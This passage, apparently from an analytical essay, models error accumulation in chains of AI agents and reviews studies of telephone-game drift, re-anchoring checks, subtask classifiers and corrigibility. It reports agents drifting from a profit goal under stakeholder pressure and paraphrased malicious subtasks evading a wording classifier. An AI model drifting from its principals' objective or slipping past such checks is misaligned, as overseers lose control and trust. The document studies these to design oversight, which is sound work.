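For β = 0.7 this gives 8.4, rounded up to nine. The experimenters set the 0.7 themselves, as the probability that a query would depend on earlier ones. A β of 0.9 would give 29 steps, so the formula gives fewer checks when errors last longer. In their published summary, Fan and colleagues recommend more frequent re-grounding when dependence is strong, which makes better sense. Under their assumptions, nine steps is roughly how long an error takes to fade by itself. It isn't a safe depth for a chain of briefs, because the right interval there also depends on the drift per layer and the resources each check uses.

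### Bias and variance in language models' errors

The crossover depth depends on the ratio of noise to bias, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a similar ratio for single AI systems. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same model. The error of the average answer gave the bias, and the scatter around it gave the variance. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires. Their main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

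I = variance / (bias² + variance)

For a single layer of a relay, this would be I = σ²/(σ² + b²), so the crossover depth is I/(1 − I). When I is 0.5, bias already matters as much as noise at the first layer. At 0.9 the crossover comes after 9 layers, and at 0.99 after 99. The director's layers have a value of 0.96.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every task and frontier model tested. Because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had more error-incoherence at similar accuracy. In a test with o4-mini, averaging several answers lowered error-incoherence, because variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged while bias stayed the same.

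This only seems to contradict the additive model, in which bias takes a growing share of the error as a chain gets longer, because an agent answering one question can see the question throughout, and the possible error of a multiple-choice answer doesn't grow with the number of steps. The results are more relevant to the size of σ within one layer. If longer reasoning doubles a layer's noise and leaves its bias unchanged, the crossover depth quadruples. Conversely, averaging four independent drafts at every layer would bring the director's crossover down from 25 layers to about 6, because it would halve the noise without reducing the bias.

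Variance between runs can also hide consistency within a run. An agent may choose a wrong reading at random and then keep to it for the rest of the run. In a reply to critics, a co-author of the study proposed calling what it measured "cross-sample error-consistency" and said that the study hadn't examined whether errors within a single transcript are correlated. For a relay, that correlation determines whether the deviation grows with √n or with n.

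In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a writer using the name RobertM argued that the word "incoherence" misleads, since a model with tiny errors can score very high on it. RobertM also found the results on model size mixed and thought they couldn't support conclusions about superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues, who wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, conceded that some of their writing had overstated its implications. One of them, Sohl-Dickstein, defended the effect of length as extremely robust and called the effect of size complex. Their revised blog post describes the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent.

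*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the effect of length may come from the questions. A short argument may make only one or two answers look plausible, but a long one can justify more, so answers with longer reasoning would vary more whichever model wrote them. Comparing shorter and longer answers to the same question doesn't rule this out.

Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data and found a problem with the measure. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, it is close to 1 whenever a model's most common answer is correct. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. As larger models get more questions right, their score can rise even if their answers vary less. Four other measures of inconsistency, including how often two answers to the same question differ,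 fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families examined.

This undermines the claim that larger models are more erratic. Graham and colleagues didn't re-measure the effect of length, so that question remains open. The ratio is still meaningful, because the errors of a model that is usually right are mostly random lapses. But a ratio close to 1 is a poor basis for estimating a crossover depth, since raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 moves the crossover from 19 layers to 99.

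Other studies repeat the same tasks and count how often failures recur. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, 51.9% of data-science failures recurred on all three runs, compared with 35.6% of reasoning failures and 8.3% of failures involving tools. *MortarBench* (2026) tested agents on mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each question. Agents were between 3.0 and 10.7 times as likely to make an error on the second set if they had made one on the first, depending on the model. *MortarBench* attributes such repetition to consistent false belief.

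Repeated failure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model is given two versions of each question. It always answers half the questions correctly, and on the other half it has an independent 50% chance of error on each version. An error on one version then makes an error on the other three times as likely as a correct answer would, even though the model has no bias toward any particular wrong answer. If only a fifth of the questions are hard, the ratio rises to nine. To show bias, a test has to record whether the wrong answers agree with each other.

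All these measurements compare an agent's work with a known correct answer. Hägele and colleagues warn that when the training objective is wrong, its distance from the intended objective adds a further bias, which could come to dominate as models improve. A distorted brief similarly biases the work of the last agent in a chain. Measuring b for a relay therefore requires comparing the briefs with the original objective, because scoring the last agent against its own brief misses the deviation it inherited.

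## Modelling layers that repair a brief from their own expectations

The additive models set the contraction factor λ to 1. If layers instead fill the gaps in a garbled brief with what such briefs usually contain, λ falls below 1 in the general recursion:

x(k+1) = λ·x(k) + b + noise

The noise averages to zero, so the average deviation m follows the rule m(k+1) = λ·m(k) + b. It stops changing when m = λ·m + b, which gives

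m = b / (1 − λ)

The variance v has a limit too. Multiplying the inherited deviation by λ multiplies its variance by λ², and the layer then adds noise with variance σ². Setting v = λ²·v + σ² gives

v = σ² / (1 − λ²)

Suppose the layers in the director's chain have λ = 0.8, with b = 0.2 and σ = 1 as before. The average deviation then settles at 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.0, and the variance at 1 / 0.36 = 2.78, a spread of 1.67.

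| Depth | Average deviation, λ = 1 | Average deviation, λ = 0.8 | Spread, λ = 1 | Spread, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 2.2 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.89 | 3.2 | 1.66 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.67 |

After ten layers the average is about 90% of the way to its limit, and further layers add almost nothing. The limits depend heavily on λ when it is close to 1. At λ = 0.95, the average would settle at 4.0 and the spread at 3.2.

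### Why a bounded error can still be a large one

A layer can pull a brief back towards the original objective only if it can see that objective. A layer that has nothing but the brief pulls it towards what it expects such a brief to ask for. If this default lies at a distance d from the original objective, the recursion becomes

x(k+1) = λ·x(k) + (1 − λ)·d + noise

This is the same equation with b = (1 − λ)·d, so the limit b / (1 − λ) is d, and the chain settles on the default. In the worked example, the default is only 1.0 from what the director wants, but the model doesn't limit that distance. If the typical cost-cutting brief is 5 units further towards saving than the director's, five layers with λ = 0.8 move the average deviation to 3.4. Five layers that repaired nothing and had the original bias of 0.2 would move it only to 1.0.

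Repair also shrinks the differences between orders. Suppose a second director sends an order that differs from the first by 4 units. Without repair, the two chains' final briefs still differ by 4 on average after ten layers, with a random spread of 3.2. With λ = 0.8, the average difference shrinks to 0.43, with a spread of 1.66. The repaired briefs vary less, but someone reading one of them could do little better than guess which director sent the order.

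### A Bayesian model of serial reproduction

Bartlett, who ran the experiments in which the owl became a cat, suspected in 1932 that chains of people behave this way. He called this copying from memory "serial reproduction". In another such experiment, English speakers passed on a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and dropped many of its supernatural details or replaced them with things familiar in English culture. Bartlett concluded that people reconstruct what their culture leads them to expect, and that repetition exaggerates the effect.

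Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, turned this idea into a model. Its main ingredient is a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what a reader expects before seeing the message. For a quantity on a single scale, let the prior be a bell curve with mean μ0 and variance σ0². The reader sees the message with some error of its own, with variance σx². Bayes' rule, which combines a prior with new evidence, then gives a best estimate of

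λ·(message) + (1 − λ)·μ0, where λ = 1 / (1 + σx²/σ0²)

The estimate is a weighted average of the message and the reader's expectation, with weight λ on the message. The reader draws a value from the range of plausible estimates, stores it, and reproduces it with new error. The next reader does the same with the result. Repeating this along the chain gives the recursion with a default of μ0.

The average message therefore converges to the mean of the shared prior, whatever the first message was. The distribution of messages converges to a normal distribution with variance σ0² + σx², the same as if someone drew a value from the prior and reproduced it with error. If readers always stored their best estimate instead of a random draw, the spread would be different, but the average would still converge to the prior mean.

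Noisier reading speeds up convergence because a reader who trusts the message less relies more on the prior. If the reading error is half as wide as the prior, λ is 0.8 and half of any initial difference disappears in about three layers. If the two are equally wide, λ is 0.5 and half disappears in one layer. For AI agents, this suggests that a vague brief will revert to the default faster than a precise one.

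In this model, using a prior makes a single reader's reconstruction more accurate on average, if the prior describes the usual messages well. But errors build up across layers because each one applies the same prior to a message that earlier layers have already adjusted. Unusual requirements are distorted most, and they are often the reason for writing a detailed brief. An agent that expects support teams to refuse some refunds would be right about most companies but wrong about the director's.

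### Testing the model with people

Xu and Griffiths tested the prediction by giving two groups of students different priors. Both groups learned to recognise fish from an imaginary fish farm. The fish averaged 3.66 cm in width for the first group and 4.72 cm for the second. Each student then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted another fish to match it from memory. The first student in each group saw 120 widths spread evenly from 2.63 to 5.75 cm, and each later student saw the widths the previous one had produced. There were 18 students in each chain.

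The first students' reproductions averaged 4.22 cm in one group and 4.21 cm in the other. By the 18th student, the averages were 3.20 and 3.68 cm. The chains began with identical fish and separated in the direction of the students' training, but both ended well below the widths the students had learned.

In a further experiment without training, the fish became wider in chains that began with narrow fish and narrower in chains that began with wide fish, and the average width settled at 3.54 cm. Xu and Griffiths concluded that people already expect fish to be fairly narrow and had mixed this expectation with their training. This mixing accounts for the second group, whose 3.68 cm lies between 3.54 and 4.72. It doesn't fully account for the first, whose 3.20 cm lies below both the untrained average and the trained one. The experiments support convergence towards expectations better than they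 support the exact formula.

Convergence also happens without bell curves or a single scale. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish that a chain of Bayesian learners, each learning from data the previous one produced, converges to the learners' prior. In an experiment where people learned how one quantity depends on another, their answers converged to a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship the chain started with. Later work found similar dynamics in learners that don't follow Bayes' rule, because imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction is enough to cause them.

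### Looking for a language model's default

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used the theorem in reverse, running chains to find out what GPT-4 expects. In one task, GPT-4 received a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. A program then drew a new current age at random between 1 and that prediction, and GPT-4 predicted again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each of nine kinds of question, and the chains reached a stable distribution within 1 to 11 steps. The results looked similar to people's priors where earlier studies had measured those in the same way.

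One odd result came from the task of estimating how often a coin lands heads, where most chains ended close to always or never. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offered an explanation that involves no prior. Suppose a language model always predicts the proportion of heads it has just seen, so that after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. The program then simulates 10 flips of a coin with that probability of heads, and the cycle repeats. The estimate drifts at random until a set of 10 flips is all heads or all tails, after which it can't change. Of the chains that start at 7 heads, 70% end at all heads. In the recursion, such a model has no bias and a λ of 1, and its chains end at the extremes only because the noise is zero there.

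The two explanations differ on whether the starting point matters. A chain with a real default should reach the same distribution from any start, while the wandering chain should reach all heads more often if it begins with more heads. Cui and Yu found that GPT-4o mini's results depended on the start as the second explanation predicts, while Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start. On life expectancy, all the models, including GPT-4o mini, reached the same distribution from every start.

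Someone who suspects that a relay has a default can apply the same test to briefs. One set of chains could begin with the director's rule against refusing refunds, and another with an order to refuse them wherever the law allows. If both sets end with similar rules, the layers are supplying the content themselves.

### Attractors in rewritten text

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran the largest search for defaults in ordinary text, reported in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites, using six language models that are now old. They told the models either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

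For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial one:

final score = I + s·(initial score)

If the same rule held for further runs of 50 rewrites, the score would converge to I / (1 − s), which they call the position of an *attractor*. This is the same formula as b / (1 − λ), with different letters. They define the attractor's strength as 1 − s, which isn't comparable to 1 − λ because s covers 50 steps and λ covers one. If every step pulls equally, a strength of 0.5 means a λ of about 0.986, and five layers would close only 7% of the distance to the attractor.

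Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Toxicity had the strongest attractor, and its scores soon fell to nearly zero. Positivity hardly changed when the task was to rephrase. The attractor's position also depended on the model. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

Testing each model after only one rewrite could have been misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one rewrite, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine. In the recursion, the output after one layer depends mostly on the input, and the model's default dominates only in later layers.

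Perez and colleagues avoid the word "prior" because they don't want to assume that language models have expectations in the way people do. They define an attractor only as the point where repeated rewriting would settle. This definition is also limited, because in their own data the positivity scores with both Llama 3 models ended up in two separate clusters, which a straight line with one resting point can't reproduce.

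### Telling a default from lost detail

A curve that levels off is weak evidence of repair, because loss alone can flatten it once the fragile details are gone. Repair towards a default should also make texts that start on opposite sides of that default move towards each other, and should introduce content that was never in the original.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied both the loss of details and movement from opposite sides. At each step, a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran each text through 100 chains of 100 steps each.

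One text was an invented 195-word news article about library renovations, with 26 details. On average, about 9 were left after 20 steps and still 8.8 after 100. A constant fidelity of 0.95 per step would explain the loss over the first 20 steps, but it would leave only about a tenth of one detail after 100. The name of the city survived in every chain and the vote count in 30%. Half of the hedges, such as a warning that costs were "likely to increase", disappeared after a single step, and quotations and percentages went almost as fast. Attributions also degraded, and only 1% of people who read a final version could identify the councilman who had opposed the project.

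This pattern fits a model in which details are only lost, not replaced, and a core of them survives. The messages shrank to about 50 words, and the agents didn't fill in for the lost details with generic material. When the last agent had to rewrite its message for a human reader, the number of details barely changed. The agents were told to share only the important parts, which encouraged them to leave things out, so the rate of loss may not apply to agents that have to pass on a complete brief.

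A second experiment with the same instruction found a clear default level of confidence. Ten texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale of 0 to 10. After 100 steps, the hedged texts had become more assertive and the assertive ones more cautious. They averaged about 4.4, and the gap between the extremes had shrunk from 4.8 to 0.6. If every step had pulled equally towards the default, λ would be about 0.98. If most of the movement came early, as it did with the details, the first layers had a much lower λ. Instructions could behave similarly, so that an absolute prohibition and a mild preference both drift towards the same moderate wording.

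Ghafouri and Ferrara also found that new content replaced some of what was lost. By the end, a text that set out three views on data privacy without any lists had an average of 1.1 numbered or bulleted structures and fewer than one of the three views. When the original post about a career change expressed disgust, only 4% of final versions still did, and 61% expressed hope instead.

The same study includes a result that a single scale can't explain. Of five posts that differed in emotional intensity, the second most intense began at 5.1 out of 7 and ended at 1.5, below a post that had begun at 3.2 and ended at 1.8. With λ between 0 and 1, the linear recursion can bring two averages together but can't reverse their order, so the two posts must have differed in some other way that affected the ratings. All of these results come from one model with one instruction.

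People show a similar mixture of loss and compression after only one retelling. In *Lost in Transmission* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2024), participants heard economic forecasts and were paid to pass them on accurately in voice messages. Other participants heard either the original or a retelling and reported what they believed. Switching from a pessimistic to an optimistic forecast moved beliefs 34% less after a retelling, and the effect of changing the forecast's reliability fell by 91%. In both cases, beliefs moved towards an intermediate value from both sides. The corresponding contraction factors would be about 0.66 for the forecast and 0.09 for its reliability.

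A message close to the default can also be hard to recognise as distorted. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, people rated the sweetener texts that had been through the chain as more credible than the originals, whether the original was hedged or assertive. Readers of the transmitted news article answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for the original. A director who reads only the last brief in a chain could likewise find it convincing despite the distortion.

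### The effect of temperature and instructions

The developer's settings partly determine whether a chain settles and how much it has lost by then. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated English documents into another language and back 100 times, then measured the share of statements in the result that the original supported. With French as the other language and a temperature close to zero, Llama 3.1 8B lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1.0, it kept losing accuracy.

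The steady chain had probably reached a text that translation no longer changed. It kept most of the original's facts, so there is no sign that different documents were converging on a shared default. Low temperature stops errors from accumulating here by removing the noise.

Other chains in the study levelled off because almost no accurate statements were left. When documents passed through French and Thai, with different models taking turns, only 6% to 8% of statements were still accurate after ten rounds, and 4% after 100. In a chain that used Thai alone, a report about a lorry driver's fine ended as a report about compensation for a small car. The final story is coherent, as we would expect if the models had a default, but one example can't show that other stories would end up in the same place. Repeated rephrasing also lost facts, and the loss didn't clearly level off. Mohamed and colleagues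 compared each text only with its own original, so their results are evidence of loss but don't test for a default.

Stricter translation instructions preserved more of the meaning. Perez and colleagues similarly found that attractors were weakest when the task was to rephrase the text and strongest when it was to continue it. In the one model they tested, higher temperatures strengthened the attractors for rephrasing and taking inspiration, perhaps because more random word choice makes the model follow a strict task less closely.

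Even a short request for accuracy can slow a message's drift from the original. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of social simulations with language models, repeated an experiment in which 15 agents passed on a message under instructions to be as accurate as possible. Without that phrase, the message's similarity to the original fell significantly faster. The decline didn't differ significantly from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but this is weak evidence that the two groups did equally badly. The estimated difference between them was 0.044, compared with 0.011 for the effect of removing the phrase, and it missed significance only because it was much less precise.

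Reminders helped people too. Most of the speakers studied by Graeber and colleagues could recall the forecast's reliability when asked, but didn't think of it while recording. When the recording screen reminded them to mention both the forecast and its reliability, and they had to confirm this beforehand, information about reliability was no longer lost more than the forecast itself. An equivalent prompt for an agent would name the kinds of content it tends to drop, such as exceptions and conditions.

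Instructions can only help a writer preserve information it can see. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* studied chains of agents passing notes, in which each writer saw only the previous note and its own turn. Asking writers to record their evidence, revise the inherited note or keep a structured ledger changed little.

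## Checking a brief against the original objective

An agent can't preserve a requirement it has never seen, so the obvious remedy is to show it the original objective. *Re-anchoring* means comparing a brief with that objective, not only with the previous layer's version, and correcting the brief accordingly. This pulls the brief towards what the director asked for, rather than towards the default that an agent falls back on when it repairs a garbled brief from its own expectations.

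Suppose every layer in the director's chain reads both the brief it inherits and the director's order, and gives the order a weight of w when it writes the next brief. The order has a deviation of zero, so only a share 1 − w of the inherited deviation survives:

x(k+1) = (1 − w)·x(k) + b + noise

This is the general recursion with λ = 1 − w, so the ceiling on the average deviation, b / (1 − λ), becomes

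b / w

Any fixed weight above zero sets such a ceiling, but a low ceiling requires a large weight. With w = 0.1, the ceiling is ten times the bias that one layer adds, or 2.0 in the director's chain.

| Weight on the original | Average after 5 layers | Ceiling on the average | Layers' worth of bias | Limit of the random spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | none | no limit | none |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 4.0 | 20 | 3.2 |
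| 0.1 | 0.82 | 2.0 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.2 |

A small weight makes little difference until the chain is long. Setting w = 0.1 lowers the average deviation from 1.0 to 0.82 after five layers, and from 20 to 2.0 after 100. The ceiling applies only to the average. If the noise follows a bell curve, about one long chain in 20 would still end more than 5.8 units towards saving at w = 0.1.

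*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives the same result for a single agent in continuous time. If drift arises at a rate α and a recovery mechanism removes it at a rate γ, the expected drift settles at α/γ, which is below 1 if recovery is faster than drift. The theorem assumes γ > 0, so it describes the effect of a working recovery mechanism but doesn't show that any real system has one.

### Checking every few layers

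Now suppose the layers pass on everything they inherit, but after every m layers a checker compares the brief with the original and leaves only a share r of the deviation. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the average deviation in the director's chain reaches 1.0 at the fifth layer, and the check halves it to 0.5. It reaches 1.5 at the tenth layer and 1.75 at the fifteenth. The peaks level off at a value P where each check removes exactly what five layers add, so that P = r·P + b·m. This gives

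P = b·m / (1 − r)

which is 2.0 here, the same ceiling as a weight of 0.1 at every layer. Even a perfect check, with r = 0, would let the average reach 1.0 just before each check.

Because deviation peaks just before a check, the position of the last check matters. In a five-layer chain, a single check that halves the deviation right before the work starts leaves an average deviation of 0.5. The same check after the second layer leaves 0.8, because three more layers add their bias. An early check can still save effort if agents start work before the chain is complete.

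To choose m, start from the largest average deviation the work can tolerate, T. The peak stays within it if

m ≤ T·(1 − r) / b

For T = 1.5, the limit is 3.75, so the director's chain needs a check every three layers. If the limit is below 1, even a check at every layer isn't enough, and the checks have to improve or the bias has to fall.

The longest interval within the limit also uses the fewest resources per layer. If a check uses c resources, the average per layer is c/m, or c·b / (T·(1 − r)) at the limit. The better of two kinds of check is therefore the one with the lower c / (1 − r), the resources used per share of deviation removed. A check that removes 90% of the deviation is worth up to 1.8 times the resources of one that removes half.

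This calculation covers only bias. With a halving check every three layers, the random spread still peaks at 2.0. Keeping every chain within 1.5 would also require reducing the noise.

### Getting the original to every layer

Both formulas take w and r as given. Whether they have useful values in a real chain depends on four conditions:

- The original reaches the checker intact.
- It is specific enough to judge a subtask by.
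- Where the original and the latest brief conflict, the agent follows the original.
- The checkers don't all misread the original in the same way.

If each layer has to retype the original objective for the next, the objective loses content just as any other brief does. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes two systems in which agents delegated to one another in long chains. In one, every agent had to copy the user's instructions into its message to the next, and after dozens of delegations two of the instructions had disappeared. One was a warning that the upcoming exam questions were about fictional protocols, so the agents had to look up the lectures they had received. The last agents didn't search at all. In the other system, each agent received a pointer to the stored history. In one run, an agent at depth 70 searched the whole history, found the right lectures and answered correctly.

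An agent still has to open the stored original. If the instruction to do so is passed along in the briefs, it can be lost like any other item, and with a fidelity of 0.95 per layer it would be missing from 40% of chains by the tenth layer. It is safer to put the instruction in a standing file that every layer loads, or to have software run the check regardless of what the brief contains.

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a design for US federal agencies, uses software to enforce the check. A central service must approve every delegation, and it refuses any that lacks one of the security rules attached to the original request. Layers can add rules but can't drop them. This guarantee is as strong as the software that enforces it, but it covers only rules written in machine-readable form.

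### Judging a subtask against the original

Patil's service also checks the wording of each subtask. A small language classifier compares the subtask with the user's original request, not with the previous agent's brief, and flags contradictions. An off-the-shelf classifier caught 1.7% of malicious subtasks. After training on 190 examples from government work, it caught 88.3% but flagged 12.3% of harmless ones. At that rate, about half of harmless five-layer chains would trigger at least one false alarm, assuming false alarms are independent.

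The service avoids this by overruling the classifier when a subtask contains ordinary working words such as "verify" or "calculate" and no suspicious ones. With this rule, it blocked none of the 366 harmless scenarios in Patil's benchmark. But the rule can also let through a distorted brief written in ordinary language, and the wording check caught only 13% of carefully paraphrased attacks. Limits on which operations an agent could call and what kinds of output it could return caught the rest.

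A search for contradictions also misses omissions. A brief that never mentions refunds doesn't contradict the director's rule about them. To find omissions, a checker has to look in the brief for each requirement from the original that concerns the subtask.

Detecting additions requires a different comparison. To find assumptions that orchestrators had added, Stojanovska and colleagues gave a language model the original question and the rewritten one. They told it to copy out any words that narrowed or changed which work the question was about, and to ignore instructions about answer format or web searches. Checking a brief requires a similar rule for distinguishing helpful detail from a change to the task.

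Some briefs are so vague that comparing them with the text of the original objective can't show whether they conflict with it. One of Patil's eight examples is "Assess applicant records for potential program ineligibility", which could describe a routine review or a plan to deny people benefits unfairly. The off-the-shelf classifier detected no contradiction in any of the eight, and the trained one detected none in six of them. A vague original objective causes the same problem. If the director had asked only for fair treatment of customers, a checker would have little reason to object to "apply the refund policy strictly".

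Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested what happens when a manager can demand changes but has little to check the work against. Teams of five agents wrote business reports about 43 laptops, two per laptop, using the same combination of language models for both. The manager agent could return work for changes up to twice for one report but could only comment on the other.

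Allowing work to be sent back raised token use by 51.5% and didn't improve the reports. A panel of AI judges rated them slightly less clear and less useful (4.62 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.72). They also contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The writers' first drafts were no different in the two versions, so the hedging came from revision. When told to revise, the writers typically kept most of the draft and softened its claims.

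Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should have this power only where it can verify something. Their experiment better supports withholding the power from managers that can't verify than granting it to those that can, because 85 of the 86 reports already gave every listed specification correctly, leaving a verifying manager almost nothing to fix. The loss of quality is uncertain, since two people who compared 20 of the pairs had no clear preference. The extra hedging is more certain because it shows up in a simple word count. In the periodic model, a check without a standard has an r close to 1 and adds a bias of its own, so frequent checks make the brief worse.

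A checker that can see the goal may still use it badly. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering agent that reads the overall goal and the work so far, and intervenes during the task. On seven question-answering benchmarks, an untrained steering agent raised scores by 1.84 points. Reinforcement learning increased the gain to 6.66 points with fewer than one intervention per task, and to 17.11 points when the agent intervened as often as possible. In a team of five agents, untrained steering lowered scores, while trained steering raised them by 5.34 points.

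These tasks had known answers to train on, but a director's order usually has none. The pattern still fits b·m / (1 − r), where frequent checks help only if each one removes a good part of the error. Shen and colleagues also describe verifiers that keep rejecting correct answers until an otherwise successful run fails, so a checker needs testing on good briefs as well as bad ones.

### Agents that see the goal and still drift

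An agent can see the original objective and still give it little weight. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage an invented hedge fund under standing instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to favour companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, drifted from the profit goal over 30 steps, while the newer models kept to it almost exactly.

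Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs for ten more steps, with the profit goal still in their instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal, as if λ were above 1. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

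In a longer variant, the instructions told agents to cut emissions first and switch to profit later. After taking over, most models put new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the environmental ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. An agent can therefore correct its understanding of a task without undoing the results of the old understanding, and checking only the brief would miss this.

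When the instructions stated explicitly that the budget included shares already held, GPT-5-mini went from partial to full adherence, while most other models changed little. How well a model followed instructions in a simpler test was a poor predictor of its resistance to inherited drift. Qwen3-235B was second only to the two GPT-5 models at following its standing instructions over a contradictory user message, yet it was among the models most prone to inherited drift.

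The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered after taking over under the same kind of pressure. The models are about a year old, and the main trading test continued a single drifting run, so the study is better evidence that inherited drift can happen than of how common it is. A subagent that starts with only a brief and the original objective would probably face less pressure to continue earlier decisions than one that inherits 30 steps of them.

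An experimenter can measure the weight w directly by keeping the original fixed, shifting the inherited brief, and recording how far the next brief moves. If a shift of 2 units moves the next brief by 1.6, w is 1 − 1.6/2 = 0.2. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) uses a setup that would suit this. Agents receive source evidence and the previous agent's message, and rate their support for recalling Taiwanese legislators on a seven-point scale. In one condition, the later agents don't get one of the sources.

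Repeating the goal is the simplest way to raise its weight. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had open-weight models play customers in conversations with shopping and airline agents, and restated the customer's goal at the fourth and seventh turns. They measured drift by comparing each model's word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1. The reminders reduced this measure by 6% to 12%, and an AI judge's rating of how well the customers kept to their goals rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The models had their goals from the start, so the reminders must have worked by making those goals more prominent.

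Dongre and colleagues also argue that drift settles at an equilibrium and that reminders lower it. They tested this by having models rewrite a passage over eight turns under fixed rules while new instructions contradicted those rules. They fitted a line relating the change in drift at each turn to the current level of drift, and interpreted a negative slope as a force pulling the model back.

In the recursion, that slope is λ − 1. Four of the six fitted slopes lay between −0.96 and −1.25, but random scatter around a constant level also produces a slope near −1, because an unusually high value tends to precede a lower one. The fits show that drift didn't grow unchecked over eight turns, but they are poor evidence of correction. Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but the estimate for the 70B version rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

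### A misreading that every checker shares

Suppose every checker reads the director's order as if it lay a distance a from what the director meant. Each check then pulls the brief towards a instead of zero, and the two ceilings become

a + b/w and a + b·m / (1 − r)

More frequent or more thorough checks shrink only the second term. Suppose all the checkers read "without refusing refunds" as covering only the refunds that current policy allows, so that a is 1.5. With a halving check every five layers, the average deviation peaks at 3.5. With a perfect comparison after every layer, it would still rise to 1.7 before each check and fall back only to 1.5.

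If all the checkers misread the order in the same way, the error is hard to notice from inside the chain because every brief matches their reading. If each checker misread it differently, the errors would act like noise and partly cancel. Detecting a shared misreading requires information from outside the chain. For example, the director could decide a few refund cases, and the checkers could compare their own decisions with those.

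### Corrigibility as a basin of attraction

An AI system is *corrigible* if it helps the people in charge to find and correct its mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. Paul Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible over time. This is a reason to expect λ below 1 even without scheduled checks.

Christiano argues that an agent that builds other agents normally prefers successors that share its own preferences. If these are a distorted copy of its overseer's, the distortion persists, and it can grow if the successors also copy badly. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know those only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Many imperfect starting points therefore lead towards the same acceptable outcome, which Christiano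 calls a broad basin of attraction. In the director's chain, a corrigible layer that was unsure about refusing some refunds would ask, or tell the next layer to ask.

Christiano thinks the basin is easy to enter because an agent needs little knowledge of human values to predict that people object to being misled and want an off switch to work. But the agent has to care about correction itself. If it accepts correction only because it believes it shares its overseer's long-term values, a slight difference between those values could make the two adversaries.

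Unlike the linear recursion, Christiano's claim also limits how much drift can be corrected. He expects correction to continue unless the drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility, so λ could be below 1 near the original and above 1 further out. Suppose the edge of the basin lies 5 units from the original in the director's chain, and w = 0.2. By the linear formula, about 0.8% of chains would be past the edge at any given deep layer. If chains that cross the edge don't return, the total share lost keeps rising with depth, even though the typical deviation stays bounded.

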